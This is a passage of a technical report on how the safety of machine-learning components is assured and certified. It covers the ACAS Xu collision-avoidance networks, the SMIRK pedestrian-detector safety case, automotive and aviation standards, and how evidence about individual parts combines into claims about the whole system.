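4. Repeat until no earlier situation remains, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, outside the system's range. In the second case, the method has found a complete path from a safe distance to a collision.
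5. Replay that path with the original networks, without rounding.

The search usually found a collision in under a minute, and the original networks failed in the replays too. In one encounter, a fast intruder approached a slow drone. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone couldn't get out of the way in time. In a worse case, the intruder was coming from behind, and the drone was already moving out of its path when the system turned it back.

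In a third encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the network's advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input scale. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

They then looked for conditions in which the system was safe. When the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved in about 32 minutes that the version with rounded inputs avoided every collision. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a case in which the original networks failed to avoid a collision. A supplier could make the proven speed range a condition of use, but its lower limit is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises. The supplier would also have to install the rounding step,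 because the proof does not apply to the networks without it.

The 2022 collisions do not contradict the 2017 proofs. Katz and colleagues proved that certain inputs lead to certain advisories. A drone can receive the required advisory in each of those situations and still collide, because it turns too late or because an earlier advisory, in a situation no requirement covered, put it on a bad course. The proofs also do not cover how fast the drone turns or how the system switches between its 45 networks. Similarly, the shuttle's obstacle detector could meet its contract even if the shuttle was going too fast to stop.

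Bak and Tran did not analyse the original table, so they did not show that compressing it caused the collisions. At least the first encounter looks like a problem with the system's range. Their analysis also shows that collisions are possible, not that they are common. In simulations of random encounters, they found about 17 near mid-air collisions in every 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude, and only about 7 in 150 million when the aircraft were also closing vertically. The drone was flying at no more than 343 feet per second in any of those, whereas the backward search found such a collision at 964 feet per second, which random simulation would probably have missed.

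### How much a clean test record can show

For many components, a proof is out of reach and testing has to provide most of the evidence. Suppose a detector has the same probability p of failing on each test image, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

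n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, n tests would all pass less than one time in twenty. With one failure in n tests, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

After 10,000 images without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 3 in 10,000. At ten images per second, the detector processes 36,000 images an hour, so with an error rate at the bound it would get about 11 wrong every hour. Not every error is dangerous, since the detector may get the next image right, but the test does not establish which errors are dangerous.

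For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the same formula gives 3 billion hours, or the 340,000 years of testing mentioned earlier. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years, provided nobody changed the software during that time.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered two ways around it. One was to fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the improving record, but at such low failure rates this would still take far too long. The other was to run several separately written versions of a program and use the majority output. The calculated failure rate is tiny only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had found that they often fail on the same inputs. Measuring how often they fail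 together would again require an impossibly long test. They concluded that nobody could measure software reliability at the level these systems need.

The bound assumes independent tests, and frames from a video are not independent. Suppose the 10,000 images come from a 17-minute drive past 20 pedestrians, with 500 frames of each. If the detector recognises a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, because hardly anything has changed. The 10,000 images may therefore provide little more information than 20 independent tests, which would give a bound of 3/20, or 15 per cent.

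The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 100 of 10,000 independent images show dusk and the detector gets them all right, its error rate at dusk could still be as high as 3 per cent. This matters little if dusk is equally rare in service, but a great deal if the operator extends the timetable into the evening. Once the model is retrained, earlier test results no longer count towards the bound.

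### Specifying the component's operating domain

An assessor needs an exact description of the conditions of use to judge whether a test resembles them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) (2026), develops a way to write one. It follows EASA in separating the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of its machine-learning component. The component's domain has to be more detailed because developers use it to choose training data, check whether the data are complete and decide how the component should behave outside its limits.

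Their method has five steps. Developers describe the system's users and purpose, list its operating conditions in a table, and break the system down into functions to identify the ones that use machine learning. They then derive the component's domain, including the range and distribution of each parameter, and use it to choose the network's inputs. The researchers tried this on PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that also uses networks for compression. The resulting domain was more detailed than those previously published for the same use. The researchers point out that their method meets only some of EASA's objectives, and they don't show that a more detailed domain leads to fewer collisions.

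For the ACAS Xu prototype as a whole, it may be enough to specify that the drone flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and that intruders matter within 60,760 feet. The networks' domain also has to specify the units, the direction in which angles increase and what happens at 180 degrees, where the 159-second encounter went wrong.

It also has to specify exactly when each network applies. Katz and colleagues list the nine vertical-separation times as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. Bak and Tran's list has 50 instead of 40. One is presumably a misprint, but an integrator who always picks the network with the nearest time would, with 33 seconds left, use the 40-second network under the first list and the 20-second network under the second. The drone could therefore get its advice from the wrong network even if every network met all its requirements.

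Werner and colleagues also describe Safety Net, a proposed hybrid design that saves memory while ensuring that the compressed data remain correct. This would remove disagreements between the networks and the table, like the one Katz and colleagues found. The integrator would still have to show that the table's advice prevents collisions.

### Cheaper proofs for the code around a network

The program that calculates the intruder's direction and selects the right network is conventional software. Proving properties of such code used to take experts years, but recently it has come to require much less effort. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

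The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with many automatically generated inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the researchers converted existing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed and prepared fixes.

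The proofs show that 239 of these test programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs hold within a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. If the real computer behaves differently from the model, the guarantee may not hold.

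Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a proof checker, a small program that people have verified separately, rejects any invalid proof. Mistakes an AI model makes when writing a proof therefore don't matter, and an assessor could run the checker without trusting the supplier or its AI tools. This fits EASA's approach to tool qualification.

A supplier might prove that the software in the shuttle's obstacle detector never reports "path clear" when the image is missing, and that it never writes outside its own memory. Such proofs can also expose hidden assumptions. To prove that Ariane 5's number conversion was safe, engineers would have had to state a maximum for the velocity-related value.

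The assessor still has to read the specification and judge whether it requires the right behaviour. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifying and modelling the software become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this claim, but the Tempe accident supports it. Uber's software did not crash when it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so a proof like those for the 123 libraries would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, and says they rarely trigger failures that automated tools detect. Once an engineer writes the rule down, for example "keep an object's history when its class changes",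 a prover can check whether the software follows it.

Nobody knows how to write the central rule for perception, because "report every pedestrian within 30 metres" would need a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. Proofs that require less computation don't solve this problem. The usual substitute is to prove that small changes to the pixels of a given image do not alter the label. This does not establish that the original label was right, and fog or a different camera angle can change thousands of pixels by far more than the proof covers.

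In one set of problems in the 2026 verification competition, the inputs are a vehicle's distance and a few numbers that vary the picture, which are easier to specify than pixels. One network generates an image of the vehicle from these inputs, and a second network examines the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network, so it can prove something about every image the generator can produce. To rely on such a proof for a real bus, the supplier would also have to show that the generator's images cover what the bus's camera will capture.

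## A pedestrian detector with a published safety case

Because there is no definition of a pedestrian in pixels, the makers of a pedestrian detector have to use their data, their tests and the system around the detector to argue that it is good enough for a particular use. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete argument of this kind in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), along with the software and the images.

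SMIRK is an emergency braking system that Swedish research institutes and companies built to run in a driving simulator. Its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. It works as follows:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction.
2. If less than 4 seconds remain, the software sends the latest camera image to a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters, which draws a box around any pedestrian it finds.
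3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the object in the box resembles the training images.
4. A few rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian flying through the air.
5. If the object passes all these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The safety case covers steps 2 to 4 and follows a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages. The stages involve 34 documents in total, and each stage ends with a written argument that links the evidence to a claim.

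### From hazards to a trained model

Stage 1 defines what the learned component must contribute to safety. AMLAS covers only that component and assumes engineers have already derived the right safety requirements for the whole system. At a workshop, SMIRK's developers identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes hard for no reason, which the developers call ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. SMIRK must therefore brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

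The developers chose a very narrow operational design domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, in clear weather, with the sun overhead and clean sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

Stage 2 turns the safety requirements into figures for the component:

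- It detects pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 per cent.
- It misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.
- It places the pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.
- It processes at least ten images per second.

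The requirement for sequences matters because a single miss delays braking by only a tenth of a second, while several in a row can use up the distance the car needs to stop. Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in simulation that it was adequate for SMIRK. They did not derive it from a tolerable number of accidents.

In stage 3, the developers specified and generated the data. They took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. They also sent five geometric shapes across the road, in 20 scenarios each, as examples of non-pedestrians. The simulator tracks the position of every figure, so it can label the images automatically.

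The developers used different figures for training, their own tests and the final verification. The training images show two men, a woman and a cylinder. For their own tests, the developers used another man and woman, a sphere and a cone. They reserved a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for the final verification, so the network had not been trained or tested on images of a child before then.

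Stage 4 is training. The developers chose a confidence threshold that kept false positives to one per 1,000 images in the development data. In their internal test, the rate rose to 4.2 per 1,000, mainly because the network mistook cones and spheres for people. The second network reduced the rate to 0.12 per 1,000.

### Results of the independent test

For stage 5, engineers from a company that had not helped to develop the model tested it on 208,884 new images.

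| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets every requirement. But for the sequences in the last row, their test report uses a limit of 3 per cent, while their written requirement allows only 1 per cent. The complete component fails the written requirement. The pedestrian detector alone fails too, because it produces too many false positives. Anyone can find this discrepancy by comparing the requirements with the test report, which is a good argument for publishing both.

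The testers counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the network's box and the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. A poorly fitting box around a distant child therefore counted as a false positive, even though braking would have been right. Most of the remaining false positives within 80 metres were of this kind.

The results for subgroups, at all distances, reveal weaknesses that the averages conceal:

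| Who is in the image | Found by the pedestrian detector alone | Found with the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Construction worker | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Child | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| Anyone partly outside the picture | 84.0% | 78.1% |

Distance mostly explains the trouble with detecting the child. The complete component found the child in 99.4 per cent of images within 80 metres, but in only 76 per cent beyond that, where SMIRK is not required to work. People at the edge of the picture are a more serious problem because they can be close to the car. The pedestrian detector missed 165 people within 50 metres, apparently all entering or leaving the camera's view.

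### How the out-of-distribution detector works

The second network is an out-of-distribution detector, also called a novelty detector, which the National Academies committee recommends. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to about 3 per cent of its original size and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns to reconstruct images like those in its training set, and usually does worse on unfamiliar ones. If the mean squared difference between the image and its reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and does not brake.

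The detector rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification data, but it also rejected 2,762 pedestrians, in addition to the 4,255 that the first network had already missed. All 2,762 were within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. Borg and colleagues do not explain why, but a likely reason is that the three people in the training images wore casual or business clothes.

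Once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter, so one mistaken rejection can prevent the car from braking for a person at all. This did not happen in the four main full-system scenarios with the construction worker, but four scenarios are too few to rule it out.

The detector runs only after the first network has reported a pedestrian, so it can prevent ghost braking but cannot help when the first network misses someone. When it rejects an object, SMIRK leaves the driving to the human, which is a sensible fallback when the driver is attentive. On the driverless shuttle, the same design would leave nobody to brake, so the shuttle should slow down for unfamiliar objects.

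The developers first gave the detector the whole image. That version showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone or sphere changed too little of the picture for it to detect. The final version checks only the contents of the box, and only for objects at least 10 metres away, because its results at close range were unreliable. The published tests do not show that it would detect the car leaving its operational design domain at dusk.

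### Braking in the simulator

In stage 6, the developers put the component into the complete system and drove the simulated car towards people and objects. Six pedestrian variables, including appearance, speed and crossing angle, gave 2,430 possible combinations. The developers tested 25 of these, chosen to cover every pair of values, and ran 13 more tests with geometric shapes. They then repeated all 38 tests with random changes of up to 10 per cent.

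In the 25 main scenarios with pedestrians, SMIRK always braked as soon as the time to collision fell below 4 seconds. It avoided 23 collisions. In the other two scenarios, the detector worked but the car had too little room to stop. In one, a person started walking 15 metres in front of the car, and SMIRK slowed the car from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car was still going at 15.99 metres per second when it hit them.

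The second collision is odd because full braking removed almost no speed within 20 metres, when it had removed almost 8 metres per second within 15 metres in the other scenario. Borg and colleagues say only that SMIRK "barely reduces the speed". An assessor should ask whether the brakes or the simulation behaved as intended.

### What the simulated data leave unproved

Borg and colleagues argue that they have enough evidence that the learned component is safe within its operational design domain, which exists only in the simulator. They did not systematically examine how the argument would carry over to a real vehicle, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change most.

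The 208,884 verification images show only three people. Even if these three were a random sample of real pedestrians and the detector recognised them perfectly, it could still fail on up to 63 per cent of people, according to the exact calculation behind the 3/n bound.

SMIRK's simulator also contains only objects that someone has scripted. On a real country road, a camera sees animals, signs, shadows and plastic bags, any of which a network might mistake for a person. Borg and colleagues found that the network had to be trained on images of cylinders before it could tell people from simple shapes, and they don't know how to specify an adequate set of such counterexamples for simulated data.

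Other simplifications affect the sensors. The car stood still while the developers collected the images for training and model testing. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all the shapes had another. Some of the same researchers had earlier run very similar tests in two simulators and obtained considerably different results.

A real car would need braking tests on a track and images from its own camera, taken on real roads and showing many different people. The existing safety case would still be useful as a plan for that work, because it identifies the evidence each claim needs.

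### Selling a detector before knowing the car

SMIRK's developers knew their vehicle, a simulated Audi A4, but a commercial supplier often has to design a part before it has a customer. ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, lets the supplier develop such a part as a safety element out of context. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the part's use, its surroundings and the safety requirements it will have to meet, including the integrity level, which runs from A to D (the strictest). The integrator then checks every assumption against the actual vehicle. If one is false, the integrator or the supplier has to make a change and reassess whatever it affects.

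For SMIRK, one of these assumptions might read: "The camera faces forward, delivers images 752 pixels wide and 480 pixels high, and has a 45-degree horizontal angle of view." These are the specifications of the simulated camera.

Suppose a buyer already has a camera with the same number of pixels but an angle of view of 90 degrees, which is better for seeing people at the roadside. Near the centre of the picture, the height of a person in pixels is

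h = HW / (2d × tan(θ/2))

where H is the person's height, W the width of the picture in pixels, d the distance and θ the angle of view. With the original camera, a child 1.2 metres tall is about 14 pixels high at 80 metres, the limit of SMIRK's required range. With the buyer's camera, the same child is less than 6 pixels high at that distance and reaches 14 pixels only at 33 metres.

At 70 km/h, a car is 78 metres from a standing child when the time to collision falls to 4 seconds. If the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and slow the car at 7 m/s², it needs 31 metres to stop, so the original camera leaves 47 metres to spare. With the new camera, the detector may not recognise the child reliably until the car is about 33 metres away, which leaves only 2 metres to spare. If it started braking there on a damp road, where it might slow at only 5 m/s², the car would hit the child at about 34 km/h.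 The detector would probably find the child in some earlier images, but no test supports relying on that.

SMIRK would not raise an alarm. The software accepts the images because they have the right dimensions. The out-of-distribution detector examines an object only after the first network has found a pedestrian, and in this case the network finds none.

The buyer could make the assumption hold again by installing the original type of camera, or by installing a wide-angle camera whose image is about 1,816 pixels wide and giving SMIRK only the central 752. The supplier could instead retrain the network for the new camera and repeat the verification. The buyer could also limit the system to 50 km/h, at which the car stops in about 17 metres, but would then have to show that the shorter detection range is safe enough. These fixes all depend on the supplier having written the assumption down.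 Hawkins and colleagues make the same point about cancer screening, where the developer has to define which X-ray machines and settings may supply the images.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with harm caused by malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a programming error. In the camera example, the car hits a child although nothing malfunctions. The camera works properly, and the network does what its developers trained it to do.

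ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers this kind of harm and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks. Developers who follow it identify the conditions that can make a system dangerous even when all its parts work, and change the function if the risk is too high. SMIRK's developers made such a change when they found that the out-of-distribution detector was unreliable at close range and switched it off below 10 metres.

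The standard distinguishes between dangerous scenarios that developers know about and those they have not yet discovered. Developers can test the known ones directly. They have to search for the others, then estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet one they missed. Scripted simulations are a weak basis for that estimate because they contain only scenarios that someone thought of.

Unlike ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is specific to AI. It applies to AI, mainly machine learning, in the electrical and electronic systems of mass-produced road vehicles. It addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of an AI element, systematic errors and random hardware faults. ISO's draft had separate sections on metrics and thresholds, system architecture, and data. A supplier of a pedestrian detector could use ISO/PAS 8800 to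 explain why 93 per cent is the right accuracy, which SMIRK's safety case largely does not explain.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the manufacturer to present a safety case for the complete vehicle in its intended use. For SMIRK, such a case would have to cover the radar, the brakes, the other assistance systems and the driver's role as well as the detector. For the Uber car in Tempe, it would have had to explain what replaced Volvo's emergency braking when Uber's system switched it off. UL 4600 does not set a minimum accuracy for detectors, so the manufacturer has to justify its own.

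| Document | Edition | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Harm from malfunctions |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | Harm without a malfunction |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | Safety of AI elements in road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Safety case for a complete autonomous product |

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement to publish than a full standard. ISO has listed it for revision since 10 February 2026, so suppliers who build their evidence around the first edition may soon have to update that evidence.

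A vehicle-level argument matters more when the parts of a driving system influence one another. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, explain that engineers can assure and update software modules separately if the interfaces are fixed and each module meets its specification. SMIRK fits this description fairly well, because information flows only from the sensors to the brakes. In a more advanced car, the planned route may depend on where the software expects a pedestrian to go, while that prediction depends on what the car plans to do. The car may then behave badly even if the modules pass each other permissible values. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that separate assurance reaches its limits in such systems.

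### What NVIDIA's laboratory inspects

The American chip company NVIDIA sells computers and software for automated driving and runs a laboratory that inspects its partners' products. The laboratory issues inspection certificates, and products that pass get the label "Halos Certified", after NVIDIA's safety programme.

ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited the laboratory in January 2025 under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) and its attached scope state what the laboratory may do. ANAB classes the laboratory as a "Type C (second party) body", a category for inspectors inside an organisation with its own stake in the kind of product they inspect.

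The method for every area in the scope is documentation review. Many of the criteria come from NVIDIA's own safety manuals and its safety requirements for integrators. For example, the laboratory may check whether a carmaker has met the conditions under which NVIDIA developed its computing platform as a safety element out of context. It may also inspect documents against ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and parts of United Nations vehicle regulations.

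NVIDIA has an interest in its partners' success, but it also knows its own assumptions better than anyone else. A supplier that checks whether customers respect its conditions of use does work that many integrators might otherwise neglect, though its findings are a different kind of evidence from an outsider's test.

| Assessment | Who examines what | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
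| Accreditation | ANAB examines the laboratory | The laboratory is competent, consistent and impartial in this type of inspection |
| Halos certification | The laboratory reviews a partner's design and documents | The product meets the requirements covered by the inspection |
| Final certification | An outside agency assesses the product or system | The product or system meets that agency's requirements |

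NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* states that the designation covers only the product and requirements inspected, and that final certification by an outside agency is separate. In more promotional language, the same page offers "confidence for seamless integration" and describes the programme as "independent inspection", which is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's status as a second-party body.

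ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) also emphasises independence, but it describes ANAB's independent examination of the laboratory, not the products. ANAB's director said that accreditation gives manufacturers, regulators and the public "a credible, common basis for trusting safety claims". Trust in the claims about a particular car also depends on which documents the inspectors read and which requirements they applied.

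If a company submitted a detector like SMIRK, a careful reviewer could notice that the requirements allowed repeated misses in 1 per cent of sequences while the test report allowed them in 3 per cent. The reviewer could also ask why the monitor rejected so many images of a construction worker. But someone would have to test the detector on real construction workers to find out whether it recognises them.

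## A runway-alignment study: combining evidence about parts into a claim about the whole

SMIRK's safety case covers only the learned component. In a study for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) try to connect a learned component to the hazards of a whole aircraft.

The study's hypothetical system steers an aircraft to the runway's centre line as the aircraft slows down after touchdown. It would be used if, for example, the pilots were incapacitated. The researchers assumed level A, which the draft aviation standard excludes, partly to test their method hard. The study does not represent FAA policy.

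### How the system would work

1. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, photograph the runway.
2. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, where an input filter rejects images unlike those in the training data.
3. A neural network in each subsystem estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing.
4. The flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and decides on a correction.
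5. The autopilot steers.

The study used an existing network, which other researchers had trained on 179,327 images from a flight simulator, all showing one runway from a camera on the right wing of a small Cessna. They shrank each image to 8 by 16 pixels. On test images, the average squared error was about 3 in daylight and 16 at night. This figure combines errors in metres and degrees, so it does not measure how far from the centre line the aircraft would end up.

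Paul and colleagues traced the hazards down from the aircraft to the network:

| Level | What can go wrong | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No steering, or wrong steering | The measures below |
| The three perception subsystems together | No position data, or misleading data | The flight management system announces a failure if the three sets of data disagree for ten cycles in a row |
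| Neural network | A wrong answer because the image is slightly noisy, tilted or stretched | The training data must include all known variations of this kind |
| Neural network | An image unlike the training data | The input filter blocks it, and the network gives no answer |

They rate every hazard in the first two rows as catastrophic, and they say the list is incomplete.

The network can also give a wrong answer for a normal image. Nothing inside the perception subsystem can catch this error, because the subsystem has no information about the runway beyond what the network learned. The design therefore has three subsystems and a comparison outside them.

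The comparison detects disagreement among the three networks, but the listed requirements allow all three to be identical. Three copies of one network, given images of the same worn markings in low sun, could output the same wrong position. When the flight management system announces a failure, the aircraft has no reliable position data, which the hazard table also rates as catastrophic. A human can take over in only one of the study's two scenarios, since the other has no human.

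### The three Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. A product is acceptable if it has all three:

- Intent: the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, judged by what the people who need it want.
- Correctness: the product does what the description says under foreseeable operating conditions.
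- Innocuity: anything in the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The argument for intent covers the requirements and the training data, since the data largely determine what the network does. The argument for correctness covers training and testing, and requires separate data for development and the final test.

Innocuity is the difficult one because nobody can pick out the surplus parts of a neural network. In conventional software, engineers can point to a surplus function, such as Ariane 5's alignment software, and ask what harm it could do. For the neural network, Paul and colleagues instead ask engineers to list every behaviour of the component that could contribute to harm, and to show that a requirement deals with each one. If the list is complete, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact. They concede in a footnote that proving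 the list complete is hard.

In their earlier work on a level D system, all these requirements applied to the component itself. That was not enough at level A, so they also allowed requirements on whatever receives the component's output, in this case the flight management system. The argument for the component only needs to show that these additional requirements exist. Someone else has to verify that the flight management system meets them, so they work like conditions of use for the component.

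The study shows that engineers can carry out a hazard analysis from the aircraft down to the network, derive requirements from it and write them in a machine-readable form. Paul and colleagues only argue that the system is safe, and most of their premises still lack evidence. They did not test an input filter, a flight management system or a complete landing. They also leave open how to define an abnormal image, measure the network's failure probability, check that the data are representative and detect failures in operation.

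### Chaining guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning connects parts more strictly. If one component's guarantee implies the next one's assumption, the guarantees form a chain. For the runway system, the contracts might read as follows, with invented figures:

1. Camera: if the lens is clean and the runway is lit, the image is sharp.
2. Perception: if the image is sharp, the reported position is within 1 metre of the true one.
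3. Flight management: if the reported position is within 2 metres of the true one, the system commands a turn towards the centre line whenever the aircraft is more than 5 metres away from it.
4. Autopilot: if it receives such a command, the aircraft starts to turn within half a second.

The network's error of 1 metre is within the 2 metres that the flight management system assumes, so a clean lens and a lit runway are enough to conclude that an aircraft 6 metres off the centre line will turn back. If the supplier replaces the network with one that is accurate to 1.5 metres, nobody has to reassess the flight management system. If the replacement is accurate only to 2.5 metres, it doesn't meet the assumption and the conclusion no longer follows.

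As with the collision-avoidance networks, the contracts also have to cover what happens over time, because each turn changes what the cameras see next.

No supplier can promise an accuracy of 1 metre for every image, so the guarantee for perception has to be statistical. Suppose this guarantee fails on 1 landing in 1,000, and the other three guarantees each fail on 1 in 10,000. The chain then fails on at most 1.3 landings in 1,000, the sum of the four rates. This bound holds even if the failures are related, provided that each rate applies to the conditions the part meets in the installed system.

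Adding the parts' failure rates gives a safe bound, but that bound can never be lower than the rate of the worst part. To get a lower bound, engineers add a backup or a monitor and multiply the rates, which requires the failures to be independent.

Take another invented example. A runway detector fails on 1 approach in 1,000, and a monitor misses 1 in 100 of those failures. If the misses have nothing to do with what made the detector fail, a failure gets past both on 1 approach in 100,000. Now suppose that a tenth of the detector's failures come from low sun, which also blinds the monitor. The monitor misses all of these and 1 in 100 of the rest:

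1/1,000 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

This is about 1.1 in 10,000, eleven times the earlier figure. Even a monitor that caught every other failure would only reduce it to 1 in 10,000, so the engineers should work on the low-sun failures.

Separate certificates for the detector and the monitor could both be accurate and still not reveal this. The monitor's supplier may have measured its miss rate with artificial faults. The integrator would need to see the monitor catch about 300 real detector failures, with no misses, to be 95 per cent confident that it misses at most 1 in 100. If the detector fails once per 1,000 approaches, that would take about 300,000 approaches.

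### Two different networks for reading runway signs

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, worked harder to avoid shared causes. Their system reads the signs beside runways using two networks with different structures. Different people built them in different programming languages, and each learned from images made with a different flight simulator. A monitor compares the results and marks the output as invalid unless both networks report the same sign and their boxes around it overlap sufficiently.

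Dmitriev and colleagues argue that two level D networks and a monitor can together meet level C. Of the 23 objectives they analysed, they met 14 directly and covered four by testing the models rather than the final code. For the other five, including those on traceability and test coverage, they rely on having two dissimilar networks.

Those five therefore depend on the networks failing independently, but Dmitriev and colleagues don't report how often both misread the same sign. Both sets of images had to show the same three airports, so the networks could fail on the same inputs, as separately written programs often do.

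They also chose the monitor's threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, rather than to meet a tolerable error rate. They based it on overlaps with a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54. These figures must contain a misprint, because values between 0 and 1 with this mean cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47.

### When a better part makes the whole worse

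*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports a case in which replacing a part with a more accurate one made the rest of the system worse, although a chain of contracts suggests that such a replacement is always safe.

Their system finds cars and pedestrians with two cameras mounted side by side. A first model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right images. Nearby points shift more, so the software can convert disparity into depth and build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Separate detectors then look for cars and pedestrians in the cloud.

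Wu and colleagues replaced the first model with one trained for a different target, and the average disparity error on the test data fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors on the new model's output. The table gives the average precision in three dimensions for two detector designs (higher is better).

| Task and design | With the old model | With the better model |
|---|---|---|
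| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |

The last row is unchanged, but that detector also got worse, from 50.5 to 48.3, when they scored it on a bird's-eye view.

Results for cars and pedestrians got worse for different reasons. The old model had an error of 1.32 for points within 20 metres and about 1.1 for points farther away, while the new one had an error of about 1.2 at every distance. The nearby points improved the average, but most of the cars were farther away, where the new model was worse. Disparity errors also matter more at a distance. Depth equals a constant C divided by disparity, so a small disparity error e changes a depth z by about ez²/C, which is 16 times as much at 40 metres as at 10.

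The test for pedestrians counted only those within 20 metres, where the new model was better. But the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, and Wu and colleagues think the noisier points made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained it only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the new model did help, raising the scores from 30.5 to 34.2 and from 44.1 to 46.1.

They describe another mechanism, in which errors cancel out. Suppose a car averages two distance sensors, one of which reads a metre too long and the other a metre too short. The average is right until somebody repairs one sensor, and then it is off by half a metre.

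The supplier of the new disparity model could truthfully certify that it was more accurate than the old one, and the output format would be unchanged, but the agreed measure of accuracy was the wrong one for finding cars.

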